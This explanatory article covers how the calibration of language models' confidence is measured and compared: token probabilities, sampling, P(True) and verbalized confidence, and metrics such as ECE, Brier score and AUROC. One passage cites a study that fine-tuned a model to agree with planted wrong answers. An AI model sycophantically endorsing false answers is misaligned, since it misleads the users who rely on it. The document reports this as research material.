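# Token probabilities and verbalized confidence as measures of language model calibration

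## What calibration is and how a model's confidence can be read

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a predictor is and how often it is right. A large language model, a program that answers questions by generating text, is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. Researchers can read a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes as it writes, from how often it repeats an answer when asked again, or from what it states about its own certainty. These readings, or confidence channels, often disagree, and studies differ on which is better calibrated.

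The idea is familiar from weather forecasting. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about seventy of them. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, includes a case where this fails. Over one three-month period, when the six-day forecast gave a 90% chance of more than 1 mm of rain in a day, that much rain fell only 60% of the time. Those forecasts were overconfident; had the rain come more often than forecast, they would have been underconfident. In symbols, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$,

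$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together. One right answer does not show whether a model's confidence in it was well placed, just as one wet day does not show whether a 70% chance of rain was a good forecast.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town and the forecaster announces 30% every morning. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone plan. They lack discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities on days when it rains than on days when it stays dry. A forecaster can also discriminate perfectly and be badly calibrated, for example by announcing 55% before every wet day and 45% before every dry one. The same holds for language models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion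 in LLM Evaluation* that two models can both be right 90% of the time and still differ greatly in value, because one gives its errors low confidence and the other gives them the same confidence as its correct answers.

### From tokens to the probability of an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature can concentrate these probabilities on the most likely tokens or spread them more evenly. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the step.

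The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, in which each of the $T$ tokens contributes its probability given everything before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Programs usually report the natural logarithm of each factor, the "logprob", which is 0 for a token with probability 1 and more negative for less likely tokens. Every factor is at most 1, so long answers get small products regardless of their quality. The usual remedy is the length-normalized likelihood, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

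Even after normalizing for length, an answer's probability depends on its wording. Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of France?" and gives the one-token answer "Paris" a probability of 0.80 (the figures here are made up). It could also reply "It's Paris", in three tokens with probabilities 0.10, 0.95 and 0.90. The product is about 0.09 and the geometric mean about 0.44. Both replies make the same claim, but the second scores lower because the model seldom opens a reply that way, not because it is less sure of the answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, make the general objection that token probabilities represent uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, not over the claim itself.

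Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this. If the prompt lists the options under letters, the answer is a single token such as "B" and there is nothing to paraphrase. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes it as crucial that the model sees the options first, since otherwise its probability is split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Much of the early evidence on token probabilities comes from this lettered format and does not necessarily apply to free-form answers.

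A token's probability depends on all the text before it. A researcher can take a finished answer, place it after some other text and read its token probabilities there. The text placed before the answer is the scoring context. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the same answer gets a different score after the question alone than after the prompt that produced it.

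### One question, five channels

Of the five ways to read a model's confidence, only token probability requires no extra step, because the model computes it while generating the answer. The other four require another question, more samples, or a reader to interpret the wording.

Sampling consistency is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with the question about France's capital. They sample many replies at temperature 1, use a second language model to reduce each reply to a short answer, and group the replies whose answers match. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go in one group, while any replies naming Rome or Berlin go in separate groups. The confidence is the largest group's share of the replies. This method counts paraphrases as the same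 answer, but it requires many samples and the grouping can be wrong.

P(True) measures a model's confidence by asking it to judge its own answer. In the procedure of Kadavath and colleagues, a new prompt shows the model the question and the proposed answer, asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False, and ends where the model would reply. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the "True" option. This is still a token probability, but the token expresses a judgment about the answer, so the measure no longer multiplies the probabilities of the answer's own tokens.

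Verbalized confidence is a number or category that the model writes when asked how sure it is. Kim and Kang asked for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct ...", so the model gives its answer and confidence together. A hedge, also called an epistemic marker, is a phrase inside the answer, such as "I think" or "probably". Models can hedge without being asked, but someone must assign a numerical value to a phrase like "probably" before it can be scored as a number.

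For the French question the five readings might look like this. The values are again illustrative.

| Channel | Reading for "Paris" | Access needed | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.80 | Token probabilities | One, the call that produces the answer |
| Sampling consistency | 18 of 20 samples: 0.90 | Text only | Twenty, plus grouping by meaning |
| P(True) | 0.93 on "True" | Token probabilities | Two: answer, then verdict |
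| Verbalized confidence | "99%" | Text only | One if requested with the answer, otherwise two |
| Hedge | None: a flat statement | Text only | One, plus a way to score the phrase |

A single question can't show whether any of these readings is calibrated. That requires collecting the same reading over hundreds of questions and comparing it with how often the answers were right. A model can be calibrated on one type of reading but not on another.

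The choice of confidence measure often depends on what access a model allows, before calibration is considered. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) divides methods into white-box ones, which use a model's internal outputs such as token probabilities, and black-box ones, which use only its text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use both, but customers of commercial models may not be able to. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to obtain logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a developer who requested them from the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro got an error message, reported in the post *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error stating that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought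 before answering, do not support logprobs. Another thread there, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes a partial workaround in which setting reasoning effort to "none" restores the probabilities, unless the developer also enforces a fixed output format. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its documentation, states that the compatibility layer that lets OpenAI's software call Claude always leaves the logprobs field empty. Support changes from one model version to the next, and forum posts are weak evidence about any particular version. Still, users of a commercial reasoning model should expect to work from text alone, which rules out token probability and the standard form of P(True).

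Most people who use language models never see the token probabilities. They see only the reply, including any hedges or percentages in it, and many of the automated programs that act on the reply also receive only its text.

### Answer logit, indirect logit and verbalized probability

Lin and colleagues drew an early and influential version of these distinctions, and some papers still use their terms. In their example, GPT-3 is asked for 952 − 55 and answers 897. The *answer logit* is the normalized log-probability of the tokens "897". The *indirect logit* is the log-probability of the token "True" when it follows the model's answer, so it is closely related to P(True). The *verbalized probability* is what the model writes after the word "Confidence:", either a number (61% in the example) or a word ("Medium").

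The difference is clearest on questions with several right answers. One of their questions asks for any prime number below 208. A model that could list all 46 and was equally likely to give any of them would assign each a probability of about 2%, so its answer logit would indicate very low confidence in an answer that is certain to be correct. An indirect logit or a verbalized probability can be close to 100% for the same answer.

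"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each labelled with the model's own success rate on problems of that type, and then tested it on unfamiliar arithmetic. The score was the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, expressed as a percentage, so lower is better. On questions with many right answers, verbalized numbers scored 22.0, the indirect logit 33.7 and the answer logit 37.4. The order reversed on multiplication and division problems with a single right answer, where the answer logit scored 10.4, the indirect logit 11.7 and verbalized numbers 15.5. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the answer logit had no training, while the other two were trained on problems that GPT-3 found much harder than the many-answer set. Still, we would expect this reversal if the answer logit performs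 poorly mainly when correct answers can take many forms.

### Confidence in an answer and uncertainty about a question

The prime-number question also illustrates the difference between confidence and uncertainty, which ordinary speech often blurs. Confidence is about how likely a particular answer, such as 897, is to be right. Some researchers use uncertainty in a narrower sense, to mean how spread out the model's possible answers to a question are. Shorinwa and colleagues note that part of the field insists on this distinction, while a large part treats uncertainty as little more than a lack of confidence.

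Sampling consistency measures how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. It works as a measure of confidence only when the question has one right answer and the model's wrong answers vary. A model asked to name a prime number may give a different answer every time and always be right. If the question is about a popular misconception, the model may repeat the same wrong answer in every sample.

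Kadavath and colleagues also define P(IK), for "I know", as the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it generates an answer. They sampled 30 answers per question and trained a model to predict the fraction that were correct, so a question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones had a target of two thirds. P(True) applies to one proposed answer rather than to the question as a whole, so it can be high for "George Washington" and low for "James Monroe" on the same question.

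A model's uncertainty is epistemic if the model lacks knowledge that more training or a search could supply, and aleatoric if the question itself leaves the answer open, as with tomorrow's temperature. Standard calibration scores do not distinguish between the two. They require the confidence and the judgment of right or wrong to refer to the same answer, a condition Kim and Kang call the alignment rule. Scoring the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own answer breaks this rule.

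### Base models, tuned models and how the question arose

Developers of a language model first train a base model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then train it further into a tuned model that follows instructions and converses. This further training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's preferences between replies to decide which outputs to reward.

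Pretraining gives us reason to expect calibrated token probabilities, because it penalizes a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. If a model put 70% on answers that were right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from them would reduce the penalty, and long training should leave few such easy improvements. Nakkiran and colleagues extend this argument from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers, proving part of it and supporting the rest with weaker theorems and experiments. Preference training instead concentrates probability on the replies that earn the most reward, which doesn't push probabilities to match how often answers are right.

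Early evidence suggested that post-training makes token probabilities less well calibrated. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large base models gave well-calibrated probabilities to lettered options. Models tuned with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities, largely fixed the problem on three tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base and post-trained models on the same subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The base model's confidence in options A to D tracked its accuracy closely, and the post-trained model's did not. Since the models people use are mostly tuned, these results raised the question of whether asking a model for its confidence works better than reading its token probabilities. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that it did, but later comparisons have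 had mixed results.

It is now less certain that tuning damages calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found in 2025 that base models answering in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated when confidence was measured by sampling, and that tuned models were not. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found the opposite. The post-trained models were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong, across three ways of measuring confidence and at every size tested. Qwen3 is only one family, but the result shows that tuning does not always damage calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the developers' technical reports and model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5,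 Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

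## What ECE, the Brier score, AUROC and selective prediction measure

Studies that compare confidence channels sometimes disagree only because they use different metrics. For each answer $i$, the usual metrics all take a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and a mark $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. But they measure different properties, so the ranking of two channels can change with the metric.

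Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Channel A gives every answer a confidence of 0.70. Channel B gives 0.99 to 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 0.60 to the other 40, of which only 13 are right. Channel A's confidence matches the model's overall accuracy exactly, but it is useless for deciding which answers to check because every answer has the same score. Channel B is overconfident in both groups, but 27 of the model's 30 errors are in the 0.60 group.

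### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), we sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin we take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and then we average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

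Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Channel A fills a single bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so its ECE is 0. Channel B fills two:

$$0.6 \times |0.95 - 0.99| + 0.4 \times |0.325 - 0.60| = 0.024 + 0.110 = 0.134.$$

On average, B's confidence is off by 13.4 percentage points, mostly because of the low group. A reliability diagram shows this by plotting each bin's accuracy against its confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and both of B's points are there. A has a perfect ECE of 0, so it ranks above B by ECE alone.

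### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the squared-error measure that Lin and colleagues applied to GPT-3, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Channel A scores $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. Channel B scores 0.147, so the order of the two channels reverses.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest probabilities get the best expected score. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, the expected squared error of reporting $p$ is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Only the first term depends on $p$, and it is smallest when $p = q$.

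Allan Murphy, writing about weather forecasts in 1973, showed that the score splits into three parts. Group the answers by their reported confidence, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ answers, confidence $p_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and let $\bar a$ be the accuracy over all answers. Then

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

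Reliability is similar to ECE but squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Despite the name, lower reliability is better, and 0 is best. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies lie from the overall accuracy. Higher is better, because resolution is large when the channel separates answers that are mostly right from answers that are mostly wrong. Uncertainty depends only on the proportion of answers that are right, so it is the same for every channel evaluated on the same answers.

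Channel B has a reliability error of 0.031, a resolution of 0.094 and an uncertainty of 0.21, so its Brier score is $0.031 - 0.094 + 0.21 = 0.147$. Channel A has no reliability error and no resolution, so its score equals the uncertainty, 0.21. B's inflated confidence values worsen its score slightly, but separating likely correct answers from likely wrong ones improves it by about three times as much.

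*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which calls resolution "refinement", recommends the calibration term of this split as a binning-free alternative to ECE. This works for a channel like B, which repeats a few values, because answers can be grouped by their exact confidence. Token probabilities differ from answer to answer, so each group would contain one answer and have an accuracy of either 0 or 1. Researchers therefore have to pool neighbouring values into bins to estimate accuracy at a given confidence.

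### AUROC and selective prediction

AUROC drops the level of confidence altogether and looks only at the order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-}).$$

The example has $70 \times 30 = 2{,}100$ pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Under channel B, the right answer has the higher confidence in $57 \times 27 = 1{,}539$ pairs, and 522 pairs are tied. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is $(1{,}539 + 261)/2{,}100 = 0.857$. Under channel A, every pair is tied, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

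Suppose we learn from other questions of the same type how often answers at each of B's two confidence values are right, and replace 0.99 with 0.95 and 0.60 with 0.325. ECE falls to 0. The Brier score falls to 0.116, because the reliability term falls to 0 and the other two terms are unchanged. AUROC stays at 0.857, because the high group still ranks above the low one. No such relabelling can help channel A, because it gives every answer the same number, and any function of that number is also the same for every answer.

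Selective prediction turns the ranking into a decision: the system answers only when confidence reaches a threshold $t$. Coverage and the error rate among the answers it keeps are

$$\mathrm{coverage}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[p_i \ge t], \qquad \mathrm{error}(t) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[p_i \ge t]\,(1-y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[p_i \ge t]}.$$

With a threshold of 0.9, the system answers only the questions in channel B's high group. This gives 60% coverage and an error rate of 5%, compared with an error rate of 30% if the system answers everything. With channel A, the system can only answer everything or nothing. Researchers often plot accuracy against the share of questions rejected. Channel B gives only two points on such a curve, and any values between them are interpolated.

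| | Channel A | Channel B | B after remapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.134 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.147 | 0.116 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Error at 60% coverage | Not available | 5% | 5% |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because inflating all of a model's confidences by the same amount doesn't change its AUROC. This objection is fair if a person will read "99%" and believe it. It matters much less for a program whose threshold was set on labelled data. For example, B abstains on the same 40 answers before and after remapping. Where to put the threshold depends on what errors and human review cost, which none of these metrics includes.

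### Why a low ECE can mislead

Channel A's perfect ECE is easy to reproduce with real models. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) measured the accuracy of an image classifier with 1,000 categories on 10,000 images, then used that accuracy as the classifier's confidence in every prediction on 40,000 other images. ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, compared with 2.59% for temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method. Accuracy stayed at 85.14% because the predictions had not changed. A paper that reported only accuracy and ECE would have ranked this trick above real recalibration methods. The Brier score, however, worsened from 22.73 to 27.51 (computed over all 1,000 categories and multiplied by 100). Chidambaram and Ge list influential papers that reported little besides accuracy and ECE, including two early studies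 of language models answering questions.

A channel can benefit from this without being constant, as long as its confidence stays near the average accuracy. One safeguard is to report how much of the range from 0 to 1 the channel uses, as *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) does with a measure called bin coverage.

ECE also depends heavily on the model's accuracy. A model that claims 99% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0.02 on an easy test where it is right 97% of the time, and 0.39 on a hard one where it is right 60% of the time. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) lists as a limitation of ECE that uniformly high confidence produces a deceptively low value when accuracy is high. The Brier score has a similar weakness, because its uncertainty term shrinks as accuracy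 moves away from 50%. A channel that always reports the model's accuracy as its confidence scores 0.21 at 70% accuracy and 0.0475 at 95%. This problem affects comparisons between models with different accuracies, but not comparisons between two channels on the same answers.

### Bins, edges and noise

The choice of how many bins to use can change ECE a lot. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives a toy example with nine predictions, where five equal-width bins produce an ECE of 0.104. Doubling the number of bins leaves half of them empty, and empty bins contribute nothing to ECE. With ten bins, we calculate an ECE of 0.176 if a prediction of exactly 0.70 goes into the bin below that edge, and 0.236 if it goes into the bin above. Nine predictions is an extreme case, but the edge problem matters particularly for verbalized confidence because models often state round numbers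 such as 70%, 80% and 90%, which fall exactly on the edges of ten equal bins.

In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recomputed ECE with different numbers of bins for two language models on multiple-choice exam questions, about 1,000 of them in English. For Meta's LLaMA-3, the English ECE nearly doubled, from 3.21% with five bins to 4.61% with ten and 6.07% with 25. For Aya, a multilingual model that is badly overconfident, ECE stayed between 19.9% and 21.7% across the same bin counts.

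The difference between the two models arises because the accuracy in a small bin is a noisy estimate. The noise mostly averages out when the true gap is large, since it raises the measured gap about as often as it lowers it, but when the true gap is near zero, the absolute value turns noise in either direction into error. If we split channel A's 100 answers at random into ten groups of ten and compare each group's accuracy with 0.70, the average gap will be about 0.11, even though the channel is perfectly calibrated. ECE is therefore biased upward, and the bias is worst for well-calibrated channels, small test sets and large numbers of bins.

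The same noise distorts error bars made by resampling the questions. Resampling adds more noise, which raises ECE even though the model's calibration hasn't changed. Zhou and colleagues used this method to estimate a 95% interval for LLaMA-3's English ECE and got 3.93% to 8.81%, which lies mostly above their estimate of 4.61%.

Small differences in ECE are therefore unreliable. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B to agree with planted wrong answers and then tested it on 1,000 exam questions. ECE rose from 0.097 (interval 0.075 to 0.126) to 0.103 (0.082 to 0.135), and a permutation test gave $p = 0.38$. Despite the paper's title, the experiment doesn't establish that calibration got worse. The increase of 0.006 is less than half the change in LLaMA-3's ECE when Zhou and colleagues went from five bins to ten.

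Wide bins have the opposite fault, because errors in different directions can cancel inside them. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with 450 wrong predictions at confidence 0.52 and 550 correct predictions at confidence 0.58. In a single bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the average confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so ECE is 0.003. If each value had its own bin, ECE would be 0.465. Channel B's ECE would be 0.134 even with a single bin, because both of its errors are in the same direction and cannot cancel.

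### Absolute gaps, squared gaps and the answer key

ECE averages the absolute gaps, but some researchers square the gaps, average them and take the square root. For channel B this gives 0.177 instead of 0.134, because the large gap in the low group counts for more. A channel that overstated every answer by 0.14 would score 0.14 either way, so it would be worse than B on absolute gaps and better on squared ones. The choice between the two depends on whether one large error is worse than many moderate ones.

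Nixon and colleagues recommend squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy, but their evidence is mixed. They ranked ten image classifiers with different calibration metrics and compared the rankings. On one dataset, the rankings agreed more when the gaps were squared, with a mean rank correlation of 0.60 against 0.43 without squaring. On another they agreed less, 0.19 against 0.35. Rankings based on squared gaps also changed more when the number of bins varied.

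All of these metrics rely on the marks $y_i$ being correct. Marking a lettered option is trivial, but free-form answers are marked by a word-overlap score or by another language model acting as judge. Zhou and colleagues point out that such graders often disagree, enough to reverse a study's conclusions. In the running example, suppose the three answers marked wrong in B's high group were in fact right but unusually worded. Correcting their marks would change ECE from 0.134 to 0.116, AUROC from 0.857 to 0.911, and the error rate at 60% coverage from 5% to zero. The change in AUROC, from only three marks out of 100, is larger than many published differences between methods. Grading errors do the most damage when they fall mostly on confident answers, because confident errors weigh heavily in all of these metrics.

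### Adaptive and smooth estimators

One response to uneven bins is to let the data set the edges. Nixon and colleagues' adaptive calibration error uses $R$ groups with equal numbers of answers. For a single confidence per answer it is

$$\mathrm{ACE} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_r - \mathrm{conf}_r\bigr|,$$

and for classifiers they also average over the possible classes. This puts narrow bins where most of the confidences are and leaves none empty. They varied the number of bins from 10 to 50 and compared the resulting rankings of several repair methods. The rankings had a mean correlation of 0.59 with adaptive bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins, so adaptive bins helped, though the choice of bin count still mattered.

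The number of bins can also depend on the data. Sahoo uses a rule of thumb based on sample size, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 questions. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which adds bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next.

Equal-sized groups have a drawback when a channel repeats a few values. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), which checks its results with several estimators, forms these groups by sorting the answers and cutting the list into equal parts. With ten groups, this procedure would split channel A's 100 tied answers arbitrarily, producing the spurious error of about 0.11 that we found by splitting A at random.

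Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, get rid of the bins. They first demonstrate how fragile binning is, by taking a nearly calibrated set of predictions and shifting each one by no more than 0.05, right answers up and wrong answers down. With 20 bins, ECE jumps from 0.06 to 0.31, since the shift pushes right and wrong answers into separate bins. Their alternative averages the signed errors $y_i - p_i$ over a neighbourhood of each confidence level $t$:

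$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t, p_i)\,(y_i - p_i)\right| dt.$$

$K_\sigma$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, folded back at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside that range. A wider curve lets more errors cancel, which lowers $\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma$. Błasiok and Nakkiran use the one width at which $\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \sigma$, so the user doesn't have to choose a width. This score hardly changes on their shifted predictions.

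They also prove that SmoothECE always lies between $d/2$ and $2\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the smallest average amount by which the confidences would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. The range is wide, but it provides a guarantee that binned ECE lacks: a channel close to calibration gets a low score, and a channel far from it does not.

For channel B, SmoothECE is 0.134, the same as ECE, because there are no opposite errors to cancel. For Nixon and colleagues' cancellation example, SmoothECE is about 0.10, between the ECE of 0.003 with one shared bin and 0.465 with two separate bins. They describe the example as extreme miscalibration, which is true in the sense that the model is always wrong at 0.52 and always right at 0.58. But moving every prediction by 0.03, to 0.55, would make it calibrated. The two papers use different meanings of "far from calibrated", and both are reasonable.

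The choice between binned and smoothed ECE may matter less in practice than the theory suggests. Chidambaram et al. (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, compared the two on pretrained image classifiers and found that they tracked each other closely. But image classifiers' confidences vary over a continuous range, while stated confidences cluster on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, argue that when most of a model's reports fall on two or three values, most bins are sparse or empty and calibration estimates become unreliable. Błasiok and Nakkiran themselves suggest giving each value its own bin in such cases, as with a set of Finnish rain forecasts that used only multiples of 10%.

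Anyone comparing published figures should also check which smoothing method each paper used. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) distinguishes Błasiok and Nakkiran's measure from another with the same name, which smooths the outcomes instead of the errors and uses a fixed width of 0.01.

### What temperature scaling can repair

A channel with good discrimination and poor calibration needs only a better translation of its numbers. Temperature scaling is the simplest such translation. It divides the model's raw scores $z$ for the possible answers, called logits, by one positive number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

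$$\hat p = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the model less confident, and a $T$ below 1 makes it more confident. The same temperature controls sampling, but here researchers fit it on questions with known answers. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed their RLHF model's calibration this way.

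Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it can correct a general excess of confidence but not every pattern of error. For a single confidence value $p$, it divides the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by $T$. For channel B, correcting 0.99 to 0.95 takes a $T$ of about 1.56. The same $T$ only lowers 0.60 to 0.565, while the low group's accuracy is 0.325. A higher $T$ wouldn't solve this, because raising $T$ moves confidence toward 0.5 but never past it. At $T = 1.56$, ECE is 0.096, the lowest value any temperature gives. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another, can map 0.99 to 0.95 and 0.60 to 0.325 exactly.

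Neither method can improve the ranking, because both preserve the order of a single confidence value (Platt scaling does so as long as its multiplier is positive). AUROC and the best available trade-off between coverage and error therefore do not change. With three or more answer options, confidence depends on the logits of all the options, so temperature scaling can reorder questions, though usually only slightly. Zhou and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 on exam questions in 15 languages. ECE fell from 23.51% to 22.56%, and AUROC was 65.19% before and after. Isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve, lowered ECE to 19.01% and left AUROC at 65.07%. AUROC rose to 84.57% only when they read the probabilities from an intermediate layer of the network, which provides a new signal instead of rescaling the old one.

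More flexible recalibration methods can change a model's answers as well as its confidence. Sahoo used matrix scaling, which mixes the log-probabilities of all four options through a fitted matrix. On 800 test questions, the ECE of the model trained to agree with wrong answers fell from 0.107 to 0.042, and its accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.3%. Part of the drop in ECE therefore comes from changed answers, and the two ECE figures are computed on different sets of answers.

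Temperature scaling's reputation also depends partly on the metric used. Nixon and colleagues ranked eight recalibration methods on one image classifier under 32 calibration metrics, and six of the eight came first under at least one metric. Temperature scaling came first only under ordinary ECE and its three closest variants.

### Low ECE with poor resolution on 842 matched answers

Channels A and B are invented, but Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast in real models. They tested five versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three factual recall tasks and three mathematics tasks. Each of the 30 combinations of model and task had 500 questions. They used 60% of the questions for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for the final test.

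The researchers compared three signals. For verbalized confidence, the model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and a fixed table converted the label to a probability. For sampling consistency, they drew ten answers at temperature 0.8 and measured the agreement. The third signal was a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state before the model started to answer. They trained the probe to predict whether the sampled answers would disagree, not whether the answer would be right. They then calibrated the signals separately for each combination of model and task.

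The prediction registered before the experiment was that sampling consistency would be the best calibrated, the probe next and verbalized confidence the worst. The results did not support it. Over all the test questions available for each signal, ECE was 0.043 for sampling, 0.037 for the probe and 0.036 for verbalized confidence, and the 95% interval for the difference between best and worst included zero.

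These figures covered different questions for different signals, so Ghosh and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 842 test questions for which they had all three signals. The model answered 28.15% of them correctly, so the uncertainty term is 0.202.

| Signal | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.0326 | 0.0366 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
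| Linear probe | 0.0338 | 0.0500 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.0680 | 0.0704 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

Verbalized confidence has the lowest ECE of the three methods, about half that of sampling consistency. The ranking by Brier score is exactly the reverse, because sampling consistency is 0.006 worse than verbalized confidence on reliability but 0.032 better on resolution. Always reporting the average accuracy would have given a Brier score of 0.202. Verbalized confidence improves on that by about 15% and sampling consistency by about 28%. ECE also depends on the number of bins, since the values for verbalized confidence and the probe are nearly equal with ten bins but clearly different with 15.

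Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low ECE of verbalized confidence to clustering near the average accuracy. This clustering is a milder form of channel A's behaviour. In nine of the ten combinations that supplied these questions, the calibrated value of verbalized confidence never exceeded 0.50.

The ECE in the table was computed on labels that had already been adjusted to match each task's results, so it doesn't measure whether the models' own words were accurate. The adjustment may also inflate the resolution figures. A signal that only reflects each task's average accuracy will still separate easy tasks from hard ones once the tasks are pooled, and that counts as resolution. The calibrated signals correlated at 0.83 across the pooled questions, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute mostly to differences in difficulty between combinations. Some of verbalized confidence's resolution of 0.0316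 probably comes from these differences too, in which case verbalized confidence is even worse at picking out wrong answers within a single task than the table suggests.

The matched questions come from only ten of the 30 combinations, and all the models are small and from one family, so these gaps may differ in size for larger models.

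## Benchmark comparisons of verbalized confidence and token probabilities

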